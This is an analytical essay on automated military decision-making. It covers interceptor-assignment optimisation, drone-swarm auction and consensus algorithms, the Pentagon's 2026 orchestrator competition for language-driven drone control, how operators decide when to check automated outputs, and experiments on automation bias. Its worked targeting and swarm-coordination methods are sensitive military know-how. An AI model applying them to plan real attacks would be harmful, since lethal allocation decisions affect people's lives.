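minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i numbers the interceptors and j numbers the threats. Vⱼ is the value of what threat j will destroy if it gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i destroys threat j. The plan is the set of numbers xᵢⱼ, each 1 if interceptor i goes to threat j and 0 otherwise. An interceptor can go to only one threat. Π multiplies the miss probabilities of all the interceptors sent at threat j, which gives the probability that the threat gets through. Interceptors sent elsewhere have xᵢⱼ = 0 and contribute a factor of 1. Multiplying by Vⱼ gives the expected loss from that threat, and Σ adds up the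 losses from all the threats.

Take three interceptors, each with a hit probability of 0.7, and two missiles. One is heading for a frigate that planners have valued at 10, the other for a supply ship valued at 6. If all three interceptors are available at once, there are four ways to use them:

| Interceptors defending the frigate | Interceptors defending the supply ship | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
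| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 6 × 1 = 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.027 = 10.16 |

The software therefore sends two interceptors to defend the frigate and one to defend the supply ship. Each ship gets one interceptor in either of the two best plans, so the real question is where to send the third. A second interceptor cuts the chance that a missile gets through from 30% to 9%, which saves 0.21 times the value of the ship. The third interceptor should therefore defend whichever ship has the higher value. If V is the value of the supply ship, the two plans are equally good when

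0.9 + 0.3V = 3 + 0.09V, so V = 10.

If V is above 10, the best plan gives the frigate one interceptor instead of two. Suppose a planner decides that the supply ship's fuel keeps the whole force at sea, and raises the ship's value from 6 to 11. The chance that the missile aimed at the frigate's crew gets through then rises from 9% to 30%, even though the radar picture and the interceptors haven't changed. If V is below 0.9, the best plan sends all three interceptors to defend the frigate. A planner who gives an old barge a value of 0.5 has therefore decided, perhaps without realising it, that nobody will defend the barge in this situation.

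People choose these values before the attack, often long before and without knowing which ships will be involved. The choice requires moral and tactical judgements that the optimisation cannot help with, such as how many sailors' lives equal a cargo of fuel, or whether a hospital ashore should count for more than the ship defending it.

The formula treats misses as independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the next one too. If two interceptors sent at the same missile always hit or miss together, the second adds nothing, and both of the leading plans have an expected loss of 4.8. The formula also assumes that the ships fire everything at once. If the attack is slow enough, they could fire one interceptor at each missile, see what survives, and then use the third. This reduces the expected loss to about 1.8 with the same weapons and values.

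Twelve interceptors and six threats allow 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, plans in which every interceptor fires. When the interceptors are interchangeable, software can find the best plan quickly by assigning them one at a time, each to the threat where it would prevent the most damage. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem, in which interceptors can differ, is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that finds the best plan quickly for every large case. Under time pressure, software often recommends a good plan rather than the best one, and an officer would find it hard to tell from the recommendation how good the plan is.

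### Dividing work without a central computer

If one computer solved the assignment problem for everyone, an enemy could disable the group by destroying or jamming that computer. CEC instead lets the controlling ship activate a set of rules under which each unit produces its own recommendations from calculations about the whole force. If the units have the same data and rules, their recommendations should fit together. But when two options are nearly equal in value, small differences in data can lead to conflicting plans. Suppose two ships value the frigate at 10, but one values the supply ship at 9.9 and the other at 10.1 because their data differ slightly. They would then calculate different plans, and each might leave a missile to the other. CEC reduces this danger by giving every unit the status of every engagement in real time.

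Small drones rarely have the bandwidth to share every measurement. Researchers have developed auction methods in which the drones exchange bids, which are numbers that score how well each drone could do a task, for example from its distance and remaining battery. The makers of military swarms seldom publish their methods, so the published algorithms show how such coordination can work but may not match any particular product.

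The contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, works much like a call for tenders. A vehicle with a task to hand out becomes the manager for that task and broadcasts a description of it, the conditions for bidding and a deadline. Vehicles that can do the task send back bids. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which reports when it has finished. Any vehicle can manage one task and bid for another, so the group has no permanent central manager.

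The effect of a lost message depends on the stage of the auction. If a bid is lost, the task may go to the second-best vehicle. If the award is lost, no vehicle starts, and the manager has to detect that no confirmation came and advertise the task again. If the award arrives but the confirmation is lost, the manager may award the task a second time and send two vehicles. If the enemy destroys the manager during the auction, the task remains undone unless another vehicle has instructions to take over.

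In 2009 Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which vehicles use to divide tasks among themselves without a manager. Each vehicle first chooses the tasks that add most to its score, skipping any for which it has a record of a higher bid. It then sends its neighbours three lists: the highest bid it knows of on each task, the vehicle that made that bid, and the time of its latest information about each vehicle. A vehicle that finds a higher bid than its own gives up the task and chooses again. The vehicles repeat these steps until nothing changes.

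In a hypothetical mission, three drones have to photograph a bridge, a crossroads and a ford, one each. Drone A can exchange messages with B, and B with C, but A and C are out of each other's range.

| | Bridge | Crossroads | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A's bid | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B's bid | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone C's bid | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Drones A and C both start by choosing the bridge, and drone B chooses the crossroads. In the first exchange, B receives A's bid of 8 and C's bid of 9 for the bridge, and records C as the winner. In the second exchange, B passes this result to A. A gives up the bridge and takes the ford, since B has already outbid it on the crossroads. The drones now cover all three places, although none of them calculated the whole plan.

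When drones can take several tasks, a drone that loses the second task on its list also drops every task it added later, because it scored those assuming it would fly from the second task's location. If a task never becomes more valuable to a drone because of the tasks it already has, and information can still travel between all the vehicles, the method is guaranteed to settle on a plan that assigns no task twice and scores at least half of the best possible total. In the example, the plan happens to be the best possible.

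A single lost message only causes a delay here, because the next message repeats the contents. But if a longer break separates B and C early on, A never receives C's bid, so both A and C fly to the bridge and no drone photographs the ford. This wastes a flight. If the drones carried explosives instead of cameras, the same failure would lead two of them to attack one vehicle and leave another alone.

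If the enemy shoots down C, its winning bid for the bridge stays in the other drones' lists, so designers have to decide how long the others should wait before treating C as lost. Too long a wait leaves C's work undone, but if the drones wait too briefly, they will take tasks from one that is only out of contact behind a hill.

The vehicles can reach agreement even if they have different information about the battlefield, because they only need to agree on the bids. But they may agree on a bad plan, since a drone that has mistaken a tractor for a tank can submit a high bid for it and win. The formula that turns distance, battery and target type into a bid serves the same purpose as the values Vⱼ, and people usually write it before the mission too.

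### Turning an order into tasks

All these methods start with a list of tasks. The Pentagon now wants software that can produce the list from an order in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026 it launched a prize competition, worth up to $100 million, for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines of different makes. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said that people should be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, without clicking through menus. He also said that the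 human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier would understand this order at once, but software has to settle several questions before acting on it.

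The software has to convert the order into fields that other programs can use, specifying the vehicles, action, condition and limits. It also has to fill gaps, such as which tracks count as threats and whether an unidentified lorry is one. The order doesn't include what the vehicles should do when a threat crosses the line, so the software has to ask, apply a standing rule or guess. Next it divides the order into tasks. One drone has to watch the line, another may have to relay messages, and the rest can land to save power. The software can then assign these tasks with an auction or a central optimiser, translate them into commands for each manufacturer's vehicle, check progress and revise the plan if something fails.

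Filling the gaps in an officer's instructions is difficult. An officer who says "unless a threat crosses" may expect a radio call if one does, while the software may be set to intercept it. Asking the officer would resolve this, but jamming or terrain may have cut the link. Breaking Defense expects that the software will have to adapt its plan without stopping for new instructions. The guidance requires it to show operators accurately how good the link is and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

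Companies differ in how they divide this work between a language model and other software. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which relied on unnamed people and a document seen by Bloomberg, describes one entry that combines four companies' products. Applied Intuition provides the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation the integration, and Noda AI the software that directs the drones. An open-source model from OpenAI translates spoken commands into digital instructions, and two of the unnamed people said it would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* (The Decoder) reports that several defence officials want a similar limit on generative AI generally. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly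 working together on the whole project.

Restricting the model to translation is sensible because a person or an ordinary program can then check its written instructions before anything moves. But a model that never controls a drone can still make intermediate decisions about targets, for example by translating "threat" into "any vehicle south of the river".

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, gives the model a much larger role. Its product, Fury, uses models that process images and language and produce actions. In an example from New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, a commander says "find the red vehicle" and Fury works out how, sending other drones to scout if it cannot see the vehicle at first. According to NextGenDefense, Fury verifies the mission plan, gives each vehicle a role, then monitors progress and adjusts the tasks. Because the same product interprets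 the order, divides it into tasks and revises them, it is more flexible when something unexpected happens, but there are fewer points at which a separate program could catch a misreading of the order. These descriptions rest on the company's claims and a staged demonstration in which a team of drones destroyed a target.

### How much of this exists?

CEC is the only system described here with a long record of service. The evidence for cooperating drones comes mostly from tests. In the Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, on 8 January 2026, one drone led three explosive drones that hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Breaking Defense noted two accounts of who chose the targets. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, said a single human operator had designated the targets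 and left the details to the software. If Auterion is right, the test showed the software dividing up and timing an attack, but not selecting targets.

For a follow-up event in summer 2026, the Pentagon asked for swarms of at least four drones run by software from more than one vendor, with successful packages ready to transfer to military units within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The solicitation, as quoted by MeriTalk, puts the systems under "meaningful human command". Two years earlier, the Pentagon had hired three companies to build prototype software for swarms of "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). The four-drone minimum doesn't show how large a swarm the software could run, but public demonstrations remain far short of the earlier goal. TechRadar calls true swarming largely unproven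 in combat.

The Orchestrator is still a prototype. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the competition ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The organisers had planned for six months. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. The announcement gives no figures on how often the software misinterpreted an order or how many vehicles one person managed. Later phases of the contest also cover finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder. A misinterpreted order would matter far more there than in a formation exercise.

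DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has started developing vehicles that form teams and divide the work without constant direction from a single command centre, according to Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* (2026). One operator or a small team would still supervise the group. Some machines would scout while others carried loads, relayed messages or acted as decoys. If some were lost, the remaining machines would replan without waiting for detailed orders.

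### Where a person can enter

Nobody can approve every match between a sensor measurement and a track in a shared picture. If 50 sensors each measure 100 objects every four seconds, the network has to match 1,250 measurements a second. People can set the identification rules and threat criteria before the mission. During the mission, they can look up which sensors support a track, change its label, and separate tracks that the software has wrongly joined, if they notice the mistake in time.

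In weapon assignment, people set the value of each defended asset, such as a supply ship, and decide how many interceptors to hold in reserve. If there is time, an officer can also approve or change the plan before launch. The officer would have little basis for judging the plan if the display showed only the best one. If it also showed the second-best plan, and the ship value at which that plan would become the better choice, the officer could see that the recommendation depends on someone's earlier estimate of the ship's worth.

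In an auction with a manager, a person can confirm the award before the winning vehicle starts. Designers could require this for attacks and let the vehicles assign scouting and relay tasks themselves. The consensus method has no single award to confirm, because the plan emerges from many exchanges between vehicles. An operator can approve the plan once the vehicles agree on it, but a lost drone or a new target may change it a minute later. People can still decide beforehand which tasks are open to bidding, how to score them, and which assignments the vehicles may not change on their own.

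With an orchestrator, the operator words the order and can correct the software's interpretation of it if the software displays that interpretation before sending out the tasks. This check is worth the delay because the operator can see, for example, that "threat" has become "any vehicle south of the river" and correct it. If jamming then cuts the link, the vehicles can keep replanning within their existing limits, and the operator may not learn what they changed until contact returns.

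## How much trust does delegation require?

An operator who supervises a network of sub-systems sees few of their decisions and can check even fewer, so the operator must trust the rest. How much trust this requires depends on how much harm an error would do, how well a check would work, and how many other sub-systems contributed to the result.

### Trust, reliance, confidence and trustworthiness

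Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. An officer on a frigate trusts the classifier if he expects its labels to be right, and relies on it when he acts on one. An officer who distrusts the classifier may still act on its label because he has eight seconds left and no other information. Another may trust it but work out the label herself because she trusts her own judgement more. A log that shows a crew following the software every time is therefore poor evidence that the crew trusts it.

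A system's trustworthiness is how capable it actually is. "Confidence" has no settled meaning. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that some writers reserve "trust" for cases that involve the other party's motives and use "confidence" for the rest. Others use "confidence" for a judgement about a single event. In that sense, an officer can have little confidence in one label, because the radar echo was faint, and still trust the classifier. A third meaning is the confidence score that software attaches to its own output. The paper cites a US Air Force targeting program that estimated its own success rate at 90% when the true figure was nearer 25%.

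Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness in the current conditions. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to reject a useful one. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

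If a combat system has an excellent tracker and a mediocre classifier, no single level of trust in the whole system can be well calibrated. Lee and See call the ability to tell such components apart functional specificity. Trust should also change over time, for example falling when fog degrades an infrared camera and recovering when the fog clears. People can base their trust on a system's past performance, how it works, or its intended purpose. Hardly anyone can follow how a learned classifier works, so operators have to depend more on its record and purpose.

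### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that people can rely on machines but not trust them. In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Suppose a colleague walks past your door at five to twelve every day, and you use this as a signal to leave for class. If she doesn't come one day, you may be disappointed, but she hasn't wronged you. If she had promised to knock, you could feel betrayed. Baier held that only people can be trusted in this fuller sense.

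*In AI We Trust* (2020), by the philosopher Mark Ryan, applies the distinction to AI. A person can have confidence in an AI, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable to what it does, just as with someone they trust. But Ryan argues that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal, and a trusted party that acts from goodwill or obligation. Software has no feelings towards its operator and cannot answer for what it does. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy may divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it. He takes the same view of networks that mix people and software. Customers of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms but trust the company.

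Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can trust objects too. He holds that to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone who crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because they examine it before each step. On firm ground, the same person walks without thinking about the ground and is shocked if it gives way. Tallant, another philosopher, makes a similar argument about people who trust a ladder to hold their weight.

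Nguyen rejects the view that anyone who trusts an object really trusts its maker. His example is a climber who has to decide whether a particular rope will still hold after years of use, which the maker's good intentions do not settle. He adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nguyen accepts that trust between people is a separate form of trust. His account is more useful for describing operators. An officer who relies on the tracker but keeps comparing it with the raw radar picture may catch a merged track that an officer who has stopped comparing will miss. Ryan is right about responsibility, but his point doesn't depend on the word "trust", since a climber can trust a rope and still hold its manufacturer responsible. Balis and O'Neill avoid the dispute by defining trust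 in AI as positive expectations about its performance, without reference to motives. For military purposes, it is enough that the operator is willing to depend on a result he or she cannot fully check.

Good performance has to include avoiding civilian harm as well as hitting targets. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a system that reliably strikes enemy vehicles regardless of nearby civilians with one that strikes less often because its designers built in restraint. A peacekeeping force could reasonably distrust a drone that an army at war finds trustworthy. Reliability figures should therefore count a strike on the right vehicle as an error if the mission's limits on civilian harm ruled it out.

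### When to accept a result without checking it

An operator who checks every output loses much of the benefit of delegation, but without any checks every error gets through. To find when a check stops being worthwhile, let r be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the loss from checking, including any harm from the delay. If the output is wrong, the check catches the error with probability d.

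Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − r)L. With one, it is c + (1 − r)(1 − d)L, because some errors get past. The check therefore saves (1 − r)dL and costs c, so the operator should skip it when

(1 − r)dL < c, which is the same as r > 1 − c/(dL).

Suppose c = 1 and L = 1,000, so that an uncaught error is a thousand times as bad as the trouble of checking. If the check catches half of all errors, the operator should skip it only when r is above 1 − 1/500 = 0.998. If it catches one error in ten, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/100 = 0.99.

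A poor check thus reduces the trust needed to skip it without making the system any safer. The table shows the results for r = 0.995.

| | Check catches half of errors | Check catches one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the check | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss with the check | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Better choice | Check | Skip |

A navy would do better to improve a bad display than to conclude, even correctly, that its officers have no reason to spend time looking at it. In this example, improving the display would reduce the expected loss from 5 to 3.5. The formula also leaves out a third choice, not using the output. If the poor check is the only one available and acting on the output would bring a benefit of less than 5, the operator should not act on it.

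The formula assumes that checks never reject correct outputs, and that catching an error prevents the whole loss. Officers do reject correct outputs, for example by deleting a genuine track because it looks false. Suppose the better check wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of 100. This adds about 1 to the average loss from checking and lowers the threshold for skipping the check from 0.998 to about 0.996.

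The reliability figure also has to match the conditions. A classifier might be right 99.9% of the time on the open sea but 97% of the time in a crowded strait, with a tenth of its tracks coming from the strait. Its average would be about 99.6%, and an officer who knew only that average would check everything. Checking only the tracks in the strait is better, because each check saves 15 there and only 0.5 on the open sea. Balis and O'Neill suggest that software could alert the operator when incoming data begin to shift, which would help show where to check. A system's estimate of its own reliability is a poor substitute for testing. An officer who believed the Air Force program's estimate of 90% would have expected errors in 10% of cases instead of 75%, and would have undervalued a check by a factor of 7.5.

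### Several sub-systems in a row

The result on an operator's screen usually depends on several sub-systems. Suppose there are five, as on the frigate, each 99% reliable. If their errors are independent and the result is right only when all five are right, the chance of a correct result is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

About one in 20 of the chain's results is wrong, although each sub-system errs in only one case in 100. For the chain to be right 99.8% of the time, each sub-system would have to be right about 99.96% of the time.

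An operator who considers only the component they are looking at will therefore check too little. When an output is 99% reliable, the poor check prevents exactly as much loss as it causes. For the whole chain, the same check prevents a loss of about 4.9 and causes a loss of 1.

Linked sub-systems rarely have independent errors, because they share data. One merged track, for example, causes errors in every later step. The chain can therefore be right more often than the calculation suggests, because the errors fall on the same cases. If all five sub-systems always failed together, the chain would be right 99% of the time. Testers can avoid the problem by measuring each sub-system only on cases where every earlier step was correct. Multiplying those figures gives the chain's reliability whether or not the errors are independent.

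Shared data is more dangerous when an operator treats agreement between programs as confirmation. Suppose two programs use the same track to judge whether an aircraft is hostile. In 2% of cases, the tracker has attached another aircraft's identification signal to the track, and both programs give the wrong answer. In the remaining cases, each program errs 1% of the time, independently of the other. Overall, each is wrong about 3% of the time. An operator who thought their errors were independent would expect both to be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000, but both are wrong in about one case in 50. If a third program with the same error rate used the same track, all three would still be wrong in about one case in 50.

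The same problem affects groups of ships. Ships in the US Navy's CEC network share their radar measurements, so ten ships showing the same track do not provide ten separate observations. Confirmation has to come from another source, such as a radio call to the aircraft or a camera whose data the tracker has not used. CEC shows which sensors contributed to a track, which can help an operator find another source. If the officer only looks at the same track again, d is close to zero for any error in the track.

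### Whom else does the operator have to trust?

An officer who accepts a label also trusts radars and trackers on other ships, and the links that carry their data. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, a position that arrives ten seconds late is wrong by 2.5 km unless the software corrects for the delay. An enemy may also feed in false data. Similarly, Nguyen writes in the New Statesman that when he shops from a list he shares online with his spouse, he trusts both his spouse and the technology that transmits and stores the list.

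A ship's crew can't measure whether a classifier is 99.8% reliable, so they depend on testers. Testers need roughly 1,500 error-free trials to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is better than 99.8% reliable, because a system with exactly that reliability would still have about a 5% chance of getting through them all without an error. Balis and O'Neill point out that armed forces meet their adversaries only sporadically and so get little data from real operations, which exercises only approximate. The operator has to trust that the testers ran enough trials and chose realistic ones. Because a system that passed once may not stay fit for use, Balis and O'Neill also propose a standard of "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rules that keep aircraft airworthy in service.

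People who cannot judge a system often judge its makers. Balis and O'Neill report that users of current decision-support software in British defence have high confidence in it, partly because they are few and either developed it or know the people who did. They also cite a retired French colonel, who said that parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing of their parachutes when the French Army introduced machines to do it. The army helped restore that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed.

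A single safe jump is weak evidence that the machine is reliable, since a machine that spoiled one parachute in 100 would pass 99 times out of 100. The rule is more convincing as an incentive, because it gave the supervisor a strong reason to maintain the machine. Developers of targeting programs rarely share the user's risk in this way. Balis and O'Neill expect fewer users to know the developers as AI systems spread, which would leave operators more dependent on institutions. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of engineers' education and the regulation of their profession.

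Integrators connect a new system to existing equipment, procedures and people. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War* that hardly anyone notices integrators while they do the job well, and that people usually blame the design or the user after a failure. Their paper is about decisions to go to war, but a frigate depends on integrators too. A tracker and a classifier from different companies could each pass their own tests and still fail together because one reports height in feet and the other is built to read metres.

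Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for Midway. American codebreakers confirmed its meaning by broadcasting a false report of a water shortage there, which the Japanese repeated in code. Müller and colleagues argue that better integration would have taught users to vary the codewords. The Americans had also broken much of the code, so careless use was only part of the problem.

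The operator also has to trust the commander who set the limits. An order to treat anything above a certain speed as hostile is safe only if the commander knows what else flies in the area. Commanders also need to trust operators, especially under mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that Australian doctrine makes this mutual trust depend on competence at the assigned task.

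Balis and O'Neill sort these kinds of dependence into five "trust points": the purpose of the system, its data, its process, its output and the organisation around it. They describe trust as the product of the five, so zero trust in one means zero trust overall. This is right in the extreme case, since an officer who believes that an enemy has falsified the data has no reason to act on the result, however good the algorithm is. But nobody has a scale for measuring trust in an organisation, so the multiplication is only a metaphor, unlike the calculation for a chain of sub-systems.

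### Stakes, reversibility and later correction

The higher the stakes, the more reliable a system has to be before an operator can reasonably skip the check. Keep c at 1 and d at 0.5. If pointing a sensor the wrong way costs 10, the operator can skip the check once the software is right more than 80% of the time. If the loss is 100,000, perhaps for a strike on an occupied building, the software has to be right more than 99.998% of the time. Testers would need about 150,000 error-free trials to show this, and few armed forces could run that many on realistic cases. Someone therefore has to check each such target. (Putting a number on the people in the building is a moral judgement, and the formula cannot make it.)

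Balis and O'Neill expect that people will always hold technology to a higher standard than error-prone humans when lives are at stake, but they warn against setting an impossible standard. The formula applies to human analysts as well as software, and an analyst who is right 97% of the time also needs checking. Stricter standards for software may still be justified, because the same fault can appear on every ship that uses it.

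Delay can lower the trust required for delegation even when the stakes are high. Suppose that losing a ship counts as a loss of 1,000, and that checking a missile track makes the interceptor launch too late in one attack out of 50. The delay then adds an expected loss of 20 to each check, and the required trust falls from 0.998 to about 0.96. An officer usually has time to check a building, so the higher requirement still applies there.

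Delegating a decision requires less trust when errors can be reversed, because they do less harm. A radar that points the wrong way can turn back within seconds, so delegating its aim takes less trust than delegating the release of a bomb, which nobody can undo. Balis and O'Neill describe how NASA underused the autonomy of its early Mars rovers for fear of a failure, and had large teams of engineers manage them closely. That caution was probably more reasonable than it sounds, because nobody could repair a rover on Mars and no enemy was hurrying the engineers.

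A later check can also reduce the loss. If an officer catches 90% of an analyst's wrong labels before anyone fires, the expected loss from each wrong label falls from 1,000 to 100, and the analyst's bar for skipping a check falls from 0.998 to 0.98. But the officer may skip the later check because the analyst is supposed to have checked already. Either of them could reasonably skip if the other checked, but if both skip, the expected loss from a wrong label is 1,000 again.

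## Do operators trust automated systems to the right degree?

In experiments, people often trust automated systems too much or too little. They follow wrong advice when a task is hard and they never learn whether the advice was right, and they ignore useful warnings after too many false alarms. When working with several machines, people can judge each one separately if they can see which one made a mistake. Otherwise, they tend to trust all of them about equally. Most participants have been students or civilian volunteers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to trained crews.

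### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Patriot crews made errors of commission in 2003 when they shot down two allied aircraft. Experiments on military tasks have mostly measured errors of commission.

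*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

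Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, a figure that includes recommendations they already agreed with. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate estimated by the statistical model was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but don't yet know its limits.

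This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The main measure counts every changed answer, whether good advice corrected a mistake or bad advice caused one. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would give 2.5, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by following even random advice. The experiment shows who is willing to take advice from an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence of who relies on that advice too much.

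*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested participants on a task they could do fairly well alone, so bad advice could make them less accurate. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

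| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, participants in the online experiment did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. When it agreed, they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65% of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine with a text box.

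Deferring to the robot made sense given what participants believed about it. When two independent judges disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, and people in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9. Their mistake was to overestimate the robot, and they had little chance of discovering this because nobody told them which answers were right. Suppose a robot were right 90% of the time. It would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in

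0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 32% of trials,

or about four trials out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six. Few people would notice the difference, and an operator who seldom learns what a strike actually hit has the same problem.

Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. An analyst can usually look at an image again or ask for another sensor, but the participants had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. The results therefore apply best to operators who have no time or means to check.

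### Are future officers less easily misled?

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice against the visible parts of the aircraft.

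The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages understate the problem because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. By both measures, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

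Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the civilians in other ways. They were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, and 59% of them studied science or engineering, against 36% of the civilians. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of these differences, but cadets who expect to identify real aircraft one day may have tried harder.

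The cadets did not distrust AI in general. On average, they scored slightly higher than the civilians on a questionnaire about trust in AI, and they were more likely to find it exciting. But they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree. Someone can like a technology and still check what it produces, so a survey of soldiers' attitudes would poorly predict how they use a classifier.

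### Ignoring good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's useful advice, was far more common than automation bias. The counts do not seem to support this. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of these easier rounds should have included AI advice. The comparison uses 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start.

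If half the advice was correct, about 258 rounds had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. Most of those first answers were probably correct too, since the cadets had got 77% of practice rounds right. Keeping a correct answer after hearing correct advice is not a rejection of the advice, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of aversion.

Older laboratory studies give clearer evidence that people underuse machines. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared warning systems that raised false alarms with systems that missed faults. False alarms harmed overall performance more, because people responded less well to warnings and were also less willing to assume that all was well when the system gave no warning. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts,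 including some bad ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

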